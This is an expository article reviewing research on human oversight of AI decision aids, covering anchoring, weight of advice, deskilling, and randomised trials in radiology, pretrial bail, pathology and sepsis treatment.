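|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 88% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 99% | 98.3% | 97.4% |

Overseer B, who rejects advice more readily, does better than the other overseer with the weakest AI and worse with the strongest. A hospital that approved its oversight arrangements for one version of the software would therefore have to check them again after an upgrade, even if the radiologists had not changed.

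The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a clot is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, overriding a "clear" reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of a clot is above 10%. An overseer who follows that rule will make the reports less accurate but still benefit patients.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse the same problem by comparing three things: the person's unaided judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. Suppose that the final decision never departs from a conclusion on which the person and the AI separately agree. The pair then beats the AI alone only if the person rescues more cases than they spoil:

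$$P(\text{person right, AI wrong, final right}) > P(\text{person wrong, AI right, final wrong})$$

In arrangement A the overseer rescues 15 cases and spoils 10. The condition does not require the overseer to be as accurate as the AI. Someone who is right 80% of the time can improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, as long as they are right on some of the cases the AI gets wrong and can tell which ones those are. A requirement of 90% unaided accuracy across all cases would be the wrong test for this purpose, because it doesn't measure whether the overseer and the AI make different mistakes.

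An overseer can meet the condition by having information that the AI lacks. Campagner and colleagues use the psychologist Meehl's term "broken leg" for cases in which human judgement correctly identifies an algorithm's error. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that this person has just broken a leg. Similarly, a radiologist may have heard from the ward about an operation missing from the data the software reads. Broken-leg cases are uncommon, though, and an overseer who thinks they have found one every day is probably making more decisions worse than better.

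Overseers can instead try to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, and the AI's stated confidence can help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used several AIs that were each right 66% of the time, but whose stated confidence differed in how well it distinguished their correct answers from their wrong ones. The better it distinguished them, the more likely participants were to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgement. Overseers who use confidence scores this way don't need much independence, but they do need the scores to stay reliable. In the study of 227 radiologists, the AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, while its uncertain recommendations did harm.

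A very strong AI can make overrides rarer as well as harder to justify. Campagner and colleagues use seven clinical case studies to describe a "dominance trap", in which an AI's large advantage discourages people from correcting it. They also find that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone despite some automation bias, provided their errors are sufficiently unrelated.

A hospital can also decide in advance which cases the overseer will judge. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo of the research organisation MITRE simulated several such policies for cancer screening. They scored each policy separately for patients and for the hospital, whose score includes the blame for any cancer that a clinician misses because of the AI.

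| Policy | For patients, compared with no AI | For the hospital, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician accepts all advice | Better | Worse |
| The clinician accepts confident advice and reads the other scans alone | Better | Worse if the clinician and AI often disagree |
| The clinician accepts only confident findings of cancer and reads the other scans alone | Better | Better |
| The same, but with the AI's advice and explanation for the other scans | Better still | Less good than without the explanations, and possibly worse than no AI |

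When the AI and the clinician disagreed often, accepting the AI's confident advice, whether or not it found cancer, gave patients about 90% more benefit than accepting all its advice. Accepting only confident findings of cancer gave them about 61% more. A hospital that chose the second policy to avoid blame would therefore give up roughly 15% of the patients' benefit. In another simulation, the clinician judged first and consulted the AI only when unsure. That policy did well for both patients and the hospital, but Lehner and Yeo used half the penalty for blame in that simulation, so its results are not directly comparable. All the inputs are invented, so the simulations show only that the choice of policy can matter as much as the quality of the AI.

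The policies in which clinicians read some scans alone achieve independence by dividing up the work. On those scans, the clinician's decision is their unaided judgement. On the scans where clinicians automatically accept the AI's confident advice, nobody oversees the individual decision. The hospital would have to justify that from the software's track record, and it would be misleading to record those scans as reviewed by a clinician.

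### A rival standard

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight without asking what the overseer could have concluded alone. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and an overseer has to meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** They can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them none.
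- **Epistemic access:** They know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** They can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or an extremely dull job may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** They want to reduce the risk, while taking proper account of other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues consider the first three together sufficient for moral responsibility. They deliberately leave out competence, although they think an incompetent overseer is unlikely to be effective. They list independent thinking only as a factor that helps. Forming a view beforehand can protect epistemic access from anchoring.

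An overseer can meet these conditions without counterfactual independence. For example, a radiologist who meets only the checking reading knows enough to reject a false flag. An overseer can also have counterfactual independence without meeting the conditions. A highly skilled radiologist has no causal power if the hospital ignores their rejections, and may lack fitting intentions if their bonus depends on clearing the queue.

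When the risk is a missed clot, epistemic access can still require independence, because the overseer has to learn somehow that the clot is there. A second detection program or a colleague who also reads the scan may alert them. If the hospital provides neither, the overseer has to find the clot themselves, and the condition amounts to the ability reading. The four conditions are therefore a better general definition of oversight than counterfactual independence, but they don't remove the need to test for counterfactual independence. Sterz and colleagues also don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough in a given setting, which someone writing a policy needs to know.

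If effective oversight depends largely on responsibility, a hospital might improve it by telling doctors that they are responsible. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). Licensed physicians diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the AI's. Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and analysed 96, 24 per group, after excluding those who failed attention checks.

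| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| It was entirely theirs | 59.6% |
| They shared it equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Prompts about it appeared when they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference, but the groups were so small that an effect of about nine percentage points in either direction remains possible. The lower accuracy with shared responsibility could be due to chance. The improvement with the prompts probably was not, but it is not clear that those physicians were better overseers. They revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, so they may have improved by accepting more correct advice. Liu and Wu do not report how often anyone rejected wrong advice. The prompts also could not help when a physician and the AI made the same mistake,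 because the case ended as soon as they agreed.

A different objection is that all these standards focus on the professional who uses the AI. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that work on oversight shares this focus, but that it matters at least as much whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it. A parole board might satisfy every interpretation of counterfactual independence and still give a prisoner no way to point out that the file describes somebody else's offence.

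The affected person may well be the one who knows about the broken leg, so listening to them can also make the decision more accurate. Ji's broader concern is that AI systems influence what people regard as realistic or worth wanting before any professional makes a decision. A later appeal does little about that. Appeals also can't replace a capable overseer, because if a hospital wrongly tells a patient that their scan is clear, the patient has no reason to question the result.

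## Measuring what overseers conclude without the AI

A hospital that needs radiologists who can find clots without the AI has to check whether its radiologists still can. The easiest method is to have them, after approving a flag, tick a box to say whether they would have found the clot anyway, but psychologists have found that people are bad at answering this kind of question.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes experiments in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and rated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who were told which outcome had supposedly happened rated it 10.8 percentage points more likely, on average, than students who were not. Fischhoff then told another group the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still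 rated it 9.2 points too high, and the small reduction could have been due to chance. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat this work and one success, which had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore what they knew.

Fischhoff's students knew an outcome, whereas an overseer knows only what the AI recommends. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, came closer to the overseer's situation by asking students to guess the years of 100 historical events and showing them another student's guesses. When students guessed first, their answers differed from the other student's by a median of 55 years. When students saw the other answer first and had to give the guess they would have made without it, the median difference was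 20 years. In an earlier experiment with the same answers, students who were free to use them differed by a median of 10 years, so trying to ignore the advice removed only a small part of its influence.

Seeing the answer first also made students trust it more. In one experiment, they put the chance that it was roughly right at 53%, compared with 48% among students who had guessed before seeing it, although by then both groups had the same information. The true figure was 18.5%. Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation, in which people mistake a guess that the advice has already influenced for independent support of it. A radiologist could make the same mistake in good faith, although specialists are probably harder to influence than students guessing dates they barely know.

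The official record may also fail to show what an overseer would have decided without the AI. Associated Press (2019) described a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, at which a court commissioner called the decision "a close call" and went along with a risk assessment tool that favoured release. The tool may have changed the commissioner's decision, or the commissioner might have released the defendant without it.

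### Withholding the advice

The alternative to asking is to give overseers some real cases without the advice. A hospital could do this in five steps.

1. Run the AI on every case and store its advice, whether or not anyone will see it.
2. Choose at random which cases to withhold the advice on, before anyone has looked at them. Indirect signs have to go too. If flagged scans move to the top of the queue, hiding the orange alert is not enough.
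3. Give overseers the time, tools and data they normally have, and keep these the same whether or not the advice is shown.
4. Record the decision before revealing anything. The hospital can then show the radiologist the AI's finding before anyone acts on the report, so that the test does not cost a patient a missed clot.
5. Score all the decisions against a reference answer that depends on neither the overseer nor the AI, such as the consensus of specialists who do not know which scans had advice.

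Accuracy on the withheld cases shows whether overseers meet the ability reading. For the same-answer reading, the useful comparison is how often their decisions match the AI's advice when they can see it and when they cannot:

$$\text{net influence} = P(\text{match} \mid \text{shown}) - P(\text{match} \mid \text{hidden})$$

Advice can push overseers toward what it recommends or away from it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls a decision "yielding" if it would match the advice only when the overseer sees it, and "contrarian" if it would match only when the overseer does not. Other decisions would match in both cases or in neither. Net influence is the share of yielding decisions minus the share of contrarian ones, so it can be zero even if the advice changes many decisions.

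### A field trial with a bail judge

One such trial took place in Dane County, where the commissioner made the close call. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the researchers simplified to cash bail or a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return to court).

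Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew what the next one would be, so prosecutors could not steer cases into one group. Dane County's *PSA 2018 Q2*, an official report from the time, confirms that the county generated scores even for cases in which the court did not see them.

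The first year produced 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first arrest. The counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* give these rates of agreement:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge agreed, advice hidden | Judge agreed, advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 70% (659 of 943) | 76% (716 of 948) |

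Net influence was about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the 76% agreement was there without the tool, so a reader who saw only that figure could have wrongly concluded that the judge largely deferred to it. With only 100 cases in each group, the standard error would have been more than six points, too large to distinguish this effect from chance.

Comparing only the total number of bail orders would not have revealed the tool's influence, because the judge gave 705 people a signature bond in each group. Seeing the advice made the judge somewhat more lenient where the tool recommended leniency and harsher where it recommended bail, and the changes cancelled out. Imai and Jiang's team could therefore report little overall effect on the judge's decisions even though the judge agreed with the tool more often after seeing its advice.

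Finding out whether the judge became more accurate was harder because of the selective labels problem. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved with a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gets around this by using the randomisation. Let $F$ be the share of cases in which the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved well with a signature bond, and $T$ the share in which such a person gets the signature bond. Researchers can observe $T$ but not $F$. Together they make up everyone who would have behaved well with a signature bond, and random assignment makes that total the same in both groups, apart from chance. So:

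$$F_{\text{shown}} - F_{\text{hidden}} = T_{\text{hidden}} - T_{\text{shown}}$$

Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, 600 people get a signature bond and behave well when the advice is hidden from the judge, and 620 do when the judge sees it. Showing the advice must then have prevented 20 needless bail orders, although nobody knows how many remain. Mistakes in the other direction are visible because those defendants get a signature bond and then miss court or commit a crime. The method assumes that the advice affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision.

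In the Wisconsin data, the judge's error rate did not change significantly. The method can detect such a change but cannot measure the error rate itself. A court could therefore learn whether a tool helps its judges, but without further assumptions it could not check whether they meet a required minimum accuracy, such as 80%, when working without the tool.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, from cases up to the end of 2019. Among defendants with the second-highest score for risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the court had the tool's output and 58% when it did not. Rates of new crime did not differ meaningfully, at 28% and 27%. Danser and colleagues suspect that the tool was poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones. They also estimate that the bail decision affected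 the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even an excellent tool would have had little to improve.

The trial did not isolate the effect of the advice on the judge. The printout listed the criminal history behind the scores, so without it the judge may have lacked facts as well as a recommendation. The lawyers at the hearing also saw the printout only in cases where the judge did, so some of the influence may have come through their arguments. A hospital would have the same problem if it hid the AI's finding from the radiologist but not from the doctor who phones to ask about the scan.

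A larger trial in four Utah counties avoided the second difficulty, because judges there made the first decision from paper files without a hearing. The trial randomised by defendant, so someone arrested twice stayed in the same group. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. The judges were much harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the score, the judge set cash bail and the tool recommended release. With the score, this fell to 46.1%. Overall agreement with the tool rose from about 42% to 48%, nearly the same net influence as in Wisconsin. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on such tools, likewise concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But the Public Safety Assessment is a fixed formula applied to a few facts, and a system that writes a persuasive argument about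 each defendant might well influence judges more.

### When overseers change during the trial

The Wisconsin analysis assumes that showing the advice in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. Imai and Jiang's team tested for such effects and found none, and they argue that counting only first arrests makes the assumption reasonable. That restriction keeps a defendant's earlier case from influencing a later one, but a judge could still get used to the tool, and Wang and Baiocchi note that the team's test may have been too weak to detect this.

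Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three ways a trial can alter the behaviour it is meant to measure. First, judges may rely more on a score they see more often. Suppose a judge follows the score only if it appears in more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows it in half of cases would find almost no influence, but if the court introduced it everywhere, the judge would follow it every time. Second, judges may stop responding if they see too many high-risk warnings. Third, they may lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes. In the last two models, a trial that shows half the advice also shows half the warnings and mistakes, so it overstates how much judges would respond to the tool in full use.

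Wang and Baiocchi calculate the size of such errors. Suppose that constant exposure would make overseers 20 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right. A trial that shows the advice in a random half of cases produces only half of that increase, so it understates the AI's long-run influence by 10 points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each extra point of indiscriminate agreement raises accuracy by 0.8 points (0.9 gained and 0.1 lost), so the trial also understates the gain in accuracy by 8 points. This tendency to agree is automation bias, but in this model it makes decisions more accurate because the AI is usually right.

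Randomising by person or by period avoids some of these problems and creates others.

| Randomise by | What the trial compares | What happens if exposure changes people |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The same overseers on different cases | Everyone is partly exposed, so the trial can understate or overstate the effect of full use |
| Person | Overseers who always get advice and others who never do | The trial captures the total effect so far, but cannot separate the first use from later habits |
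| Period | The same overseers in weeks with and without advice | Habits and lost skills carry over into the weeks without advice |

Randomising by person is the simplest way to measure the effect of full use, but it takes many overseers because their skill varies. It also assumes that the two groups do not influence each other, which is hard to ensure if they share a reading room. And if the whole department has used the software for years, the people in the "never" group have already used it too.

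Randomising by period makes it easier to hide the advice completely, including any sign of it in the queue order. But a quiet month may have easier cases than a busy one, so a trial needs many periods in random order. Because of the carry-over, the periods without advice measure how radiologists cope soon after losing the software, not how they would read scans if the hospital had never bought it. Those results are still useful to a hospital planning for an outage.

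Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026, and found that only 51 measured whether the effect changed with repeated use or lingered after the advice stopped. Researchers randomised by person in 189 of the trials, and in 65 of those each person worked both with and without advice. Another 52 trials randomised by case. An AI tool did the searching and first extraction, and a researcher then corrected 36 of its answers on whether a trial had dealt with repeated exposure. Even if some errors remain, most trials clearly did not measure these effects. Half of the trials had 28 or fewer decisions per person, too few to develop the habits of a radiologist who reads thousands of scans a year.

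### Four effects of exposure

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects to separate the effect of first using advice from those of habit and lost skill. In a simplified version of their notation, $Y_t(h, a)$ is the average quality of decisions on the overseers' $t$-th case. Here $h$ is 1 if they had advice on every earlier case and 0 if they had it on none, and $a$ is 1 if they have advice on this case and 0 if they do not. In an invented department, accuracy is 80% for $Y_t(0,0)$, 90% for $Y_t(0,1)$, 86% for $Y_t(1,1)$ and 74% for $Y_t(1,0)$.

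| Effect | Formula | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | $Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,0)$ | Always having advice, compared with never having it | +6 points |
| Immediate | $Y_t(0,1) - Y_t(0,0)$ | Getting advice for the first time | +10 points |
| Habituation | $Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,1)$ | Being used to the advice when it appears | −4 points |
| Skilling | $Y_t(1,0) - Y_t(0,0)$ | Losing the advice after always having it, compared with never having it | −6 points |

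The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, the advice is very useful at first and less useful once people are used to it. The formulas don't show why. Overseers may have stopped checking the advice or started ignoring it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them. A negative skilling effect is called deskilling, which researchers have also tried to detect among doctors who perform colonoscopies.

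If everyone in the department has used the software for years, the hospital can observe only the 86% and the 74%. Comparing them would suggest that the software adds 12 points, twice the true global effect. The other 6 points are accuracy the radiologists lost by working with it. The 74% is still the right figure for the ability reading if the policy concerns what the hospital's radiologists can do today.

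Estimating all four effects requires overseers with different histories at the same moment. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns each overseer to one of four schedules:

- advice on every case;
- advice on no case;
- no advice at first, then advice from a set point onwards;
- advice at first, then none from a set point onwards.

The set points at which access to advice changes differ from person to person, so at any moment after the start, some overseers are getting advice for the first time, some are losing it for the first time, and the rest have so far always had it or never had it. Comparing the averages of these groups gives unbiased estimates of the effects of gaining and losing advice, provided that the AI stays the same throughout and the overseers do not influence each other.

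The design needs many overseers. A trial with 28 time points has 56 schedules, so it needs at least 56 overseers, one for each. With so few on each schedule, chance differences between people can cause more error than the bias the design removes. Wang and Baiocchi compared their design with randomising by case in simulations where overseers gradually came to agree more with the AI. When constant exposure raised the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points, their design estimated the global effect more accurately only with about 175 or more overseers. When the increase was 10 points, it needed about 833. A single hospital department will usually do better to randomise by case and report that its result may not hold after years of full use. It would then need another way to measure deskilling.

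### Overseers who disagree with themselves

People do not always give the same answer to the same case. Suppose a radiologist reads a set of scans twice without advice, far enough apart to have forgotten them, and gives the same answer both times on 85%. Now suppose the second reading had included the AI's advice and the answers had differed on 15% of scans. We would expect that much disagreement even if the advice had no influence. If the standard is taken to require the same answer with and without the AI in each case, those scans would still count as failures.

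Subtracting this background inconsistency can miss strong influence from the AI, because the answers can differ on 15% of scans with or without that influence. Suppose that 70 of every 100 scans are clear, and the radiologist always gives the same answer on them. The other 30 are so close that the radiologist's answer is effectively random. Two unaided readings then differ on half of the close scans, or 15 in 100. If the radiologist instead follows the AI on every close scan in the second reading, the answers still differ on 15, because the random answers from the first reading disagree with the AI's advice half the time.

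Comparing cases where the advice is shown with cases where it is hidden distinguishes these situations. Suppose the AI agrees with the radiologist on 63 of the 70 clear scans.

| Per 100 scans | No influence | Radiologist follows the AI on all close scans |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided and advised answers differ | 15 | 15 |
| Decisions match the AI, advice hidden | 78 | 78 |
| Decisions match the AI, advice shown | 78 | 93 |

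The comparison works because random lapses go in both directions, while advice that people follow moves decisions towards it. But it gives only an average and doesn't show which decisions the advice changed. In Wisconsin, agreement rose from 70% to 76%. If the judge could have decided every case both with and without the tool's output, the two decisions might have differed in as few as 6% of cases or as many as 55%, since either figure is consistent with that rise.

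In a close case, there may be no single answer to what the overseer would have concluded without the AI. Raji and Liu allow for this in their model, where the facts of a case need not determine the decision a judge would make without advice, $D(0)$, so that decision is a matter of probability. Estimating that probability for one scan to within ten percentage points could take about 100 fresh readings by the same radiologist, but the radiologist would recognise the scan long before the last reading. A hospital could instead ask 100 radiologists to read the scan once each, but that would measure how often radiologists in general find this clot, not how likely the one who signed the report would have been to find it.

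In a few single cases, it is easier to tell what the overseer would have concluded without the AI. If a clot is so large that practically every radiologist reports it, the one who signed the report would almost certainly have reported it unaided. An overseer who wrote down a conclusion before seeing the advice has a record of what they thought then, though they might have thought something else the next day. Otherwise, the same-answer reading can be tested only for groups of cases. On the Wisconsin figures, showing the judge the tool's output led to a net increase of about 50 in the number of decisions that matched its recommendation, out of 948. Any of the 716 defendants whose decision matched could be among those whose decision the tool changed, and a defendant who wanted to appeal on that ground would have no way to find out.

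## Measuring how far advice moves the overseer

Agreement rates work well for decisions with few possible answers. When an overseer gives a number instead, such as the length of a prison sentence or the percentage of cancerous cells in a sample, researchers can measure how far the advice changed that number, but it is harder to decide whether the overseer should have changed it that much.

### Anchoring experiments

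Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, describes what is probably the best-known demonstration of anchoring. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was larger or smaller than the number it landed on. They then asked for a best estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Offering money for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

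Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested whether random numbers influence lawyers' sentencing decisions in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give the same two numbers. In both experiments, people who saw the higher number set longer sentences. Yet 79% of those who rolled the dice said the number was irrelevant to their decision.

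Kahneman later gave the average sentences in the dice experiment as eight months after a roll of nine and five months after a roll of three. He described the participants as experienced judges, but according to Englich they were junior lawyers. Experience doesn't seem to reduce the effect much, though. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe another experiment, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who heard the student demand 34 months set sentences almost eight months longer than those who heard a demand for 12 months.

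The basic effect has replicated well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested it on 6,344 people in 36 groups and found a larger effect than in the experiment they were repeating. That experiment used general-knowledge questions instead of a wheel. People told that Mount Everest is more than 2,000 feet high guessed 11,800 feet on average, while those told that it is less than 45,500 feet guessed 34,500. Both statements are true, so participants could reasonably have treated them as hints, unlike the dice.

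According to an analysis of anchoring in court rulings, quoted in a summary from Palo Alto University, a high demand gave a solid advantage to the side that started the proceedings, as long as the demand was not absurdly high. The effect was similar in civil and criminal cases, though somewhat weaker in criminal ones. Defendants could do little to reduce the influence of the first number by answering with one of their own.

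Some of the more surprising claims about anchoring have not held up. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* finds little support for the idea that people's estimates drift towards numbers that merely happen to be nearby. In *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021) twice failed to reproduce an effect from numbers shown too briefly to notice. Results for the prices people are willing to pay are mixed, as Collins shows in *Replicating anchoring effects*. A patient's room number in the corner of the screen is therefore unlikely to affect a radiologist's measurement of a tumour, but an AI's measurement is much more likely to, since the radiologist has to consider it.

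Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence of such adjustment. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* favoured another explanation, that a high demand brings incriminating arguments to mind. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce an important finding behind that theory in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*. This disagreement makes it difficult to predict which remedies will work. Warning people probably doesn't, since it made no difference when later teams repeated experiments from Epley and Gilovich's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006).

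### Weight of advice

A random number contains no information, so any movement towards it is a mistake. Advice usually does contain information, and psychologists study its influence with the judge-advisor method, which takes its name from work such as Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The "judge" is anyone who makes the final decision, in a court or elsewhere. They give a first estimate, see an adviser's estimate, and then give a final one. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

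$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI estimates 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points between the first two estimates, so the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it completely gives 1.

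The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. If the pathologist's first estimate is 49%, the AI's advice is 50% and the final answer is 52%, the weight is 3, although the estimate has moved only three percentage points. Researchers usually leave out cases of exact agreement, so the average weight describes only cases where the overseer and the AI disagreed at first.

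Weights can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A pathologist who distrusts the AI may move away from its estimate, and one who takes it as a sign that they were far too low may go past it. Some researchers set negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which hides these reactions. Others use a normalised weight, which always stays between 0 and 1:

$$\text{normalised weight} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}$$

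The table compares the measures for a first estimate of 30% and advice of 50%.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 45% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The normalised weight is the same for someone who stops at 45% and someone who overshoots to 60%. It is also positive for someone who moves away from the advice.

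Neither measure shows whether a decision changed. If a treatment requires at least 25% cancerous cells, a pathologist who moves from 30% to 40% makes the same decision, while one who moves from 24% to 26% reverses it. The method also requires a first estimate, and recording one may change how people respond to the advice. In Koehler and Beauregard's study, students stayed much further from another student's guesses when they had made their own guesses first. A weight measured this way may therefore be too low for a department where the advice is on the screen from the start.

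### Pathologists and tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how much a real AI system influenced 28 pathology experts, 25 of whom were pathologists. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with the AI's estimate on screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made sizeable errors on the others. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

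With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Everyone worked without the AI first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert switched to the AI's side of that line. The switch corrected an error 29 times and overturned a correct judgement 38 times (about 7% of all assisted judgements). Most of these switches were therefore for the worse, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. Rosbach and colleagues do not report the rate for cases where the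 expert started out right and the AI was wrong.

The mean normalised weight was 0.51. The researchers also ran a regression to estimate how closely the final answers followed each source across all the images. It gave a weight of 0.55 to the experts' own first estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. Time pressure increased the experts' apparent reliance on the AI:

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
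| Mean normalised weight | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 judgements | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

When rushed, the experts were no more likely to let the AI overturn a correct judgement, but their errors were larger when they did. Each group had only 19 such judgements, so the difference in error size could easily be due to chance.

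More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The normalised weight fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale, from under five years' experience to over 15. This implies a gap of about 0.18 between the lowest and highest levels, though only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more, perhaps because following the AI made them more confident.

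No group judged the images twice without the AI, so there is no way to tell how much the experts' answers would have changed anyway. Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 30% and the AI's is 50%. Two weeks later, the pathologist ignores the AI but says 36%. The normalised weight is 0.30. If the second estimate had been 24%, it would have been 0.19. The ordinary weights of advice would be 0.3 and −0.3, which cancel out over many cases. The normalised weights are both positive, so they don't cancel out, and ordinary inconsistency looks like reliance on the AI. Rushed estimates are presumably less consistent, which could also explain some of the increase under time pressure.

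The regression has a similar problem. When someone's first estimate is far off by chance, their next one will probably be closer to the truth, and a reasonably accurate AI's estimate will usually lie in the same direction. The AI's estimates would then help predict the experts' second answers even if the experts had never seen those estimates. Some of the 38 overturned judgements may also have been changes of mind unrelated to the AI. The experts very likely did move towards the AI's estimates, but 0.51 and 7% don't measure its influence alone.

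### Treatment plans for sepsis

In intensive care, an overseer often has to choose between whole treatment plans, and no single number describes how far apart they are. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) arranged the plans on a grid. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and with drugs called vasopressors. One axis of the grid showed how much fluid to give and the other how many vasopressors to use. The researchers could then see whether a physician chose the AI's plan, a neighboring plan, or one further away.

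The researchers gave 228 US critical care physicians between four and six difficult written cases, each with 14 to 16 possible plans. A panel of five specialists had rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice. One group of physicians saw a single recommended plan, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Every physician also judged one randomly chosen case without advice, for comparison.

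Physicians chose the recommended plan 8.0% of the time without advice and 26.8% of the time after seeing the recommendation. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. Listing a plan only as an option had a similar effect. When the listed options were poor, the share of physicians choosing one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%, and when they were good it rose from 29.7% to 57.2%. These two increases also did not differ significantly, although six cases may have been too few to detect a real difference. Advice could also steer physicians away from a good plan. When the AI wrongly listed one among the options to avoid, the share choosing a plan on that list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

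These figures suggest that the physicians were poor at judging the advice, but their final decisions were better than this would imply. Those who saw a single recommendation chose one of the panel's top-rated plans 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Physicians without advice chose a top-rated plan 47.1% of the time, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

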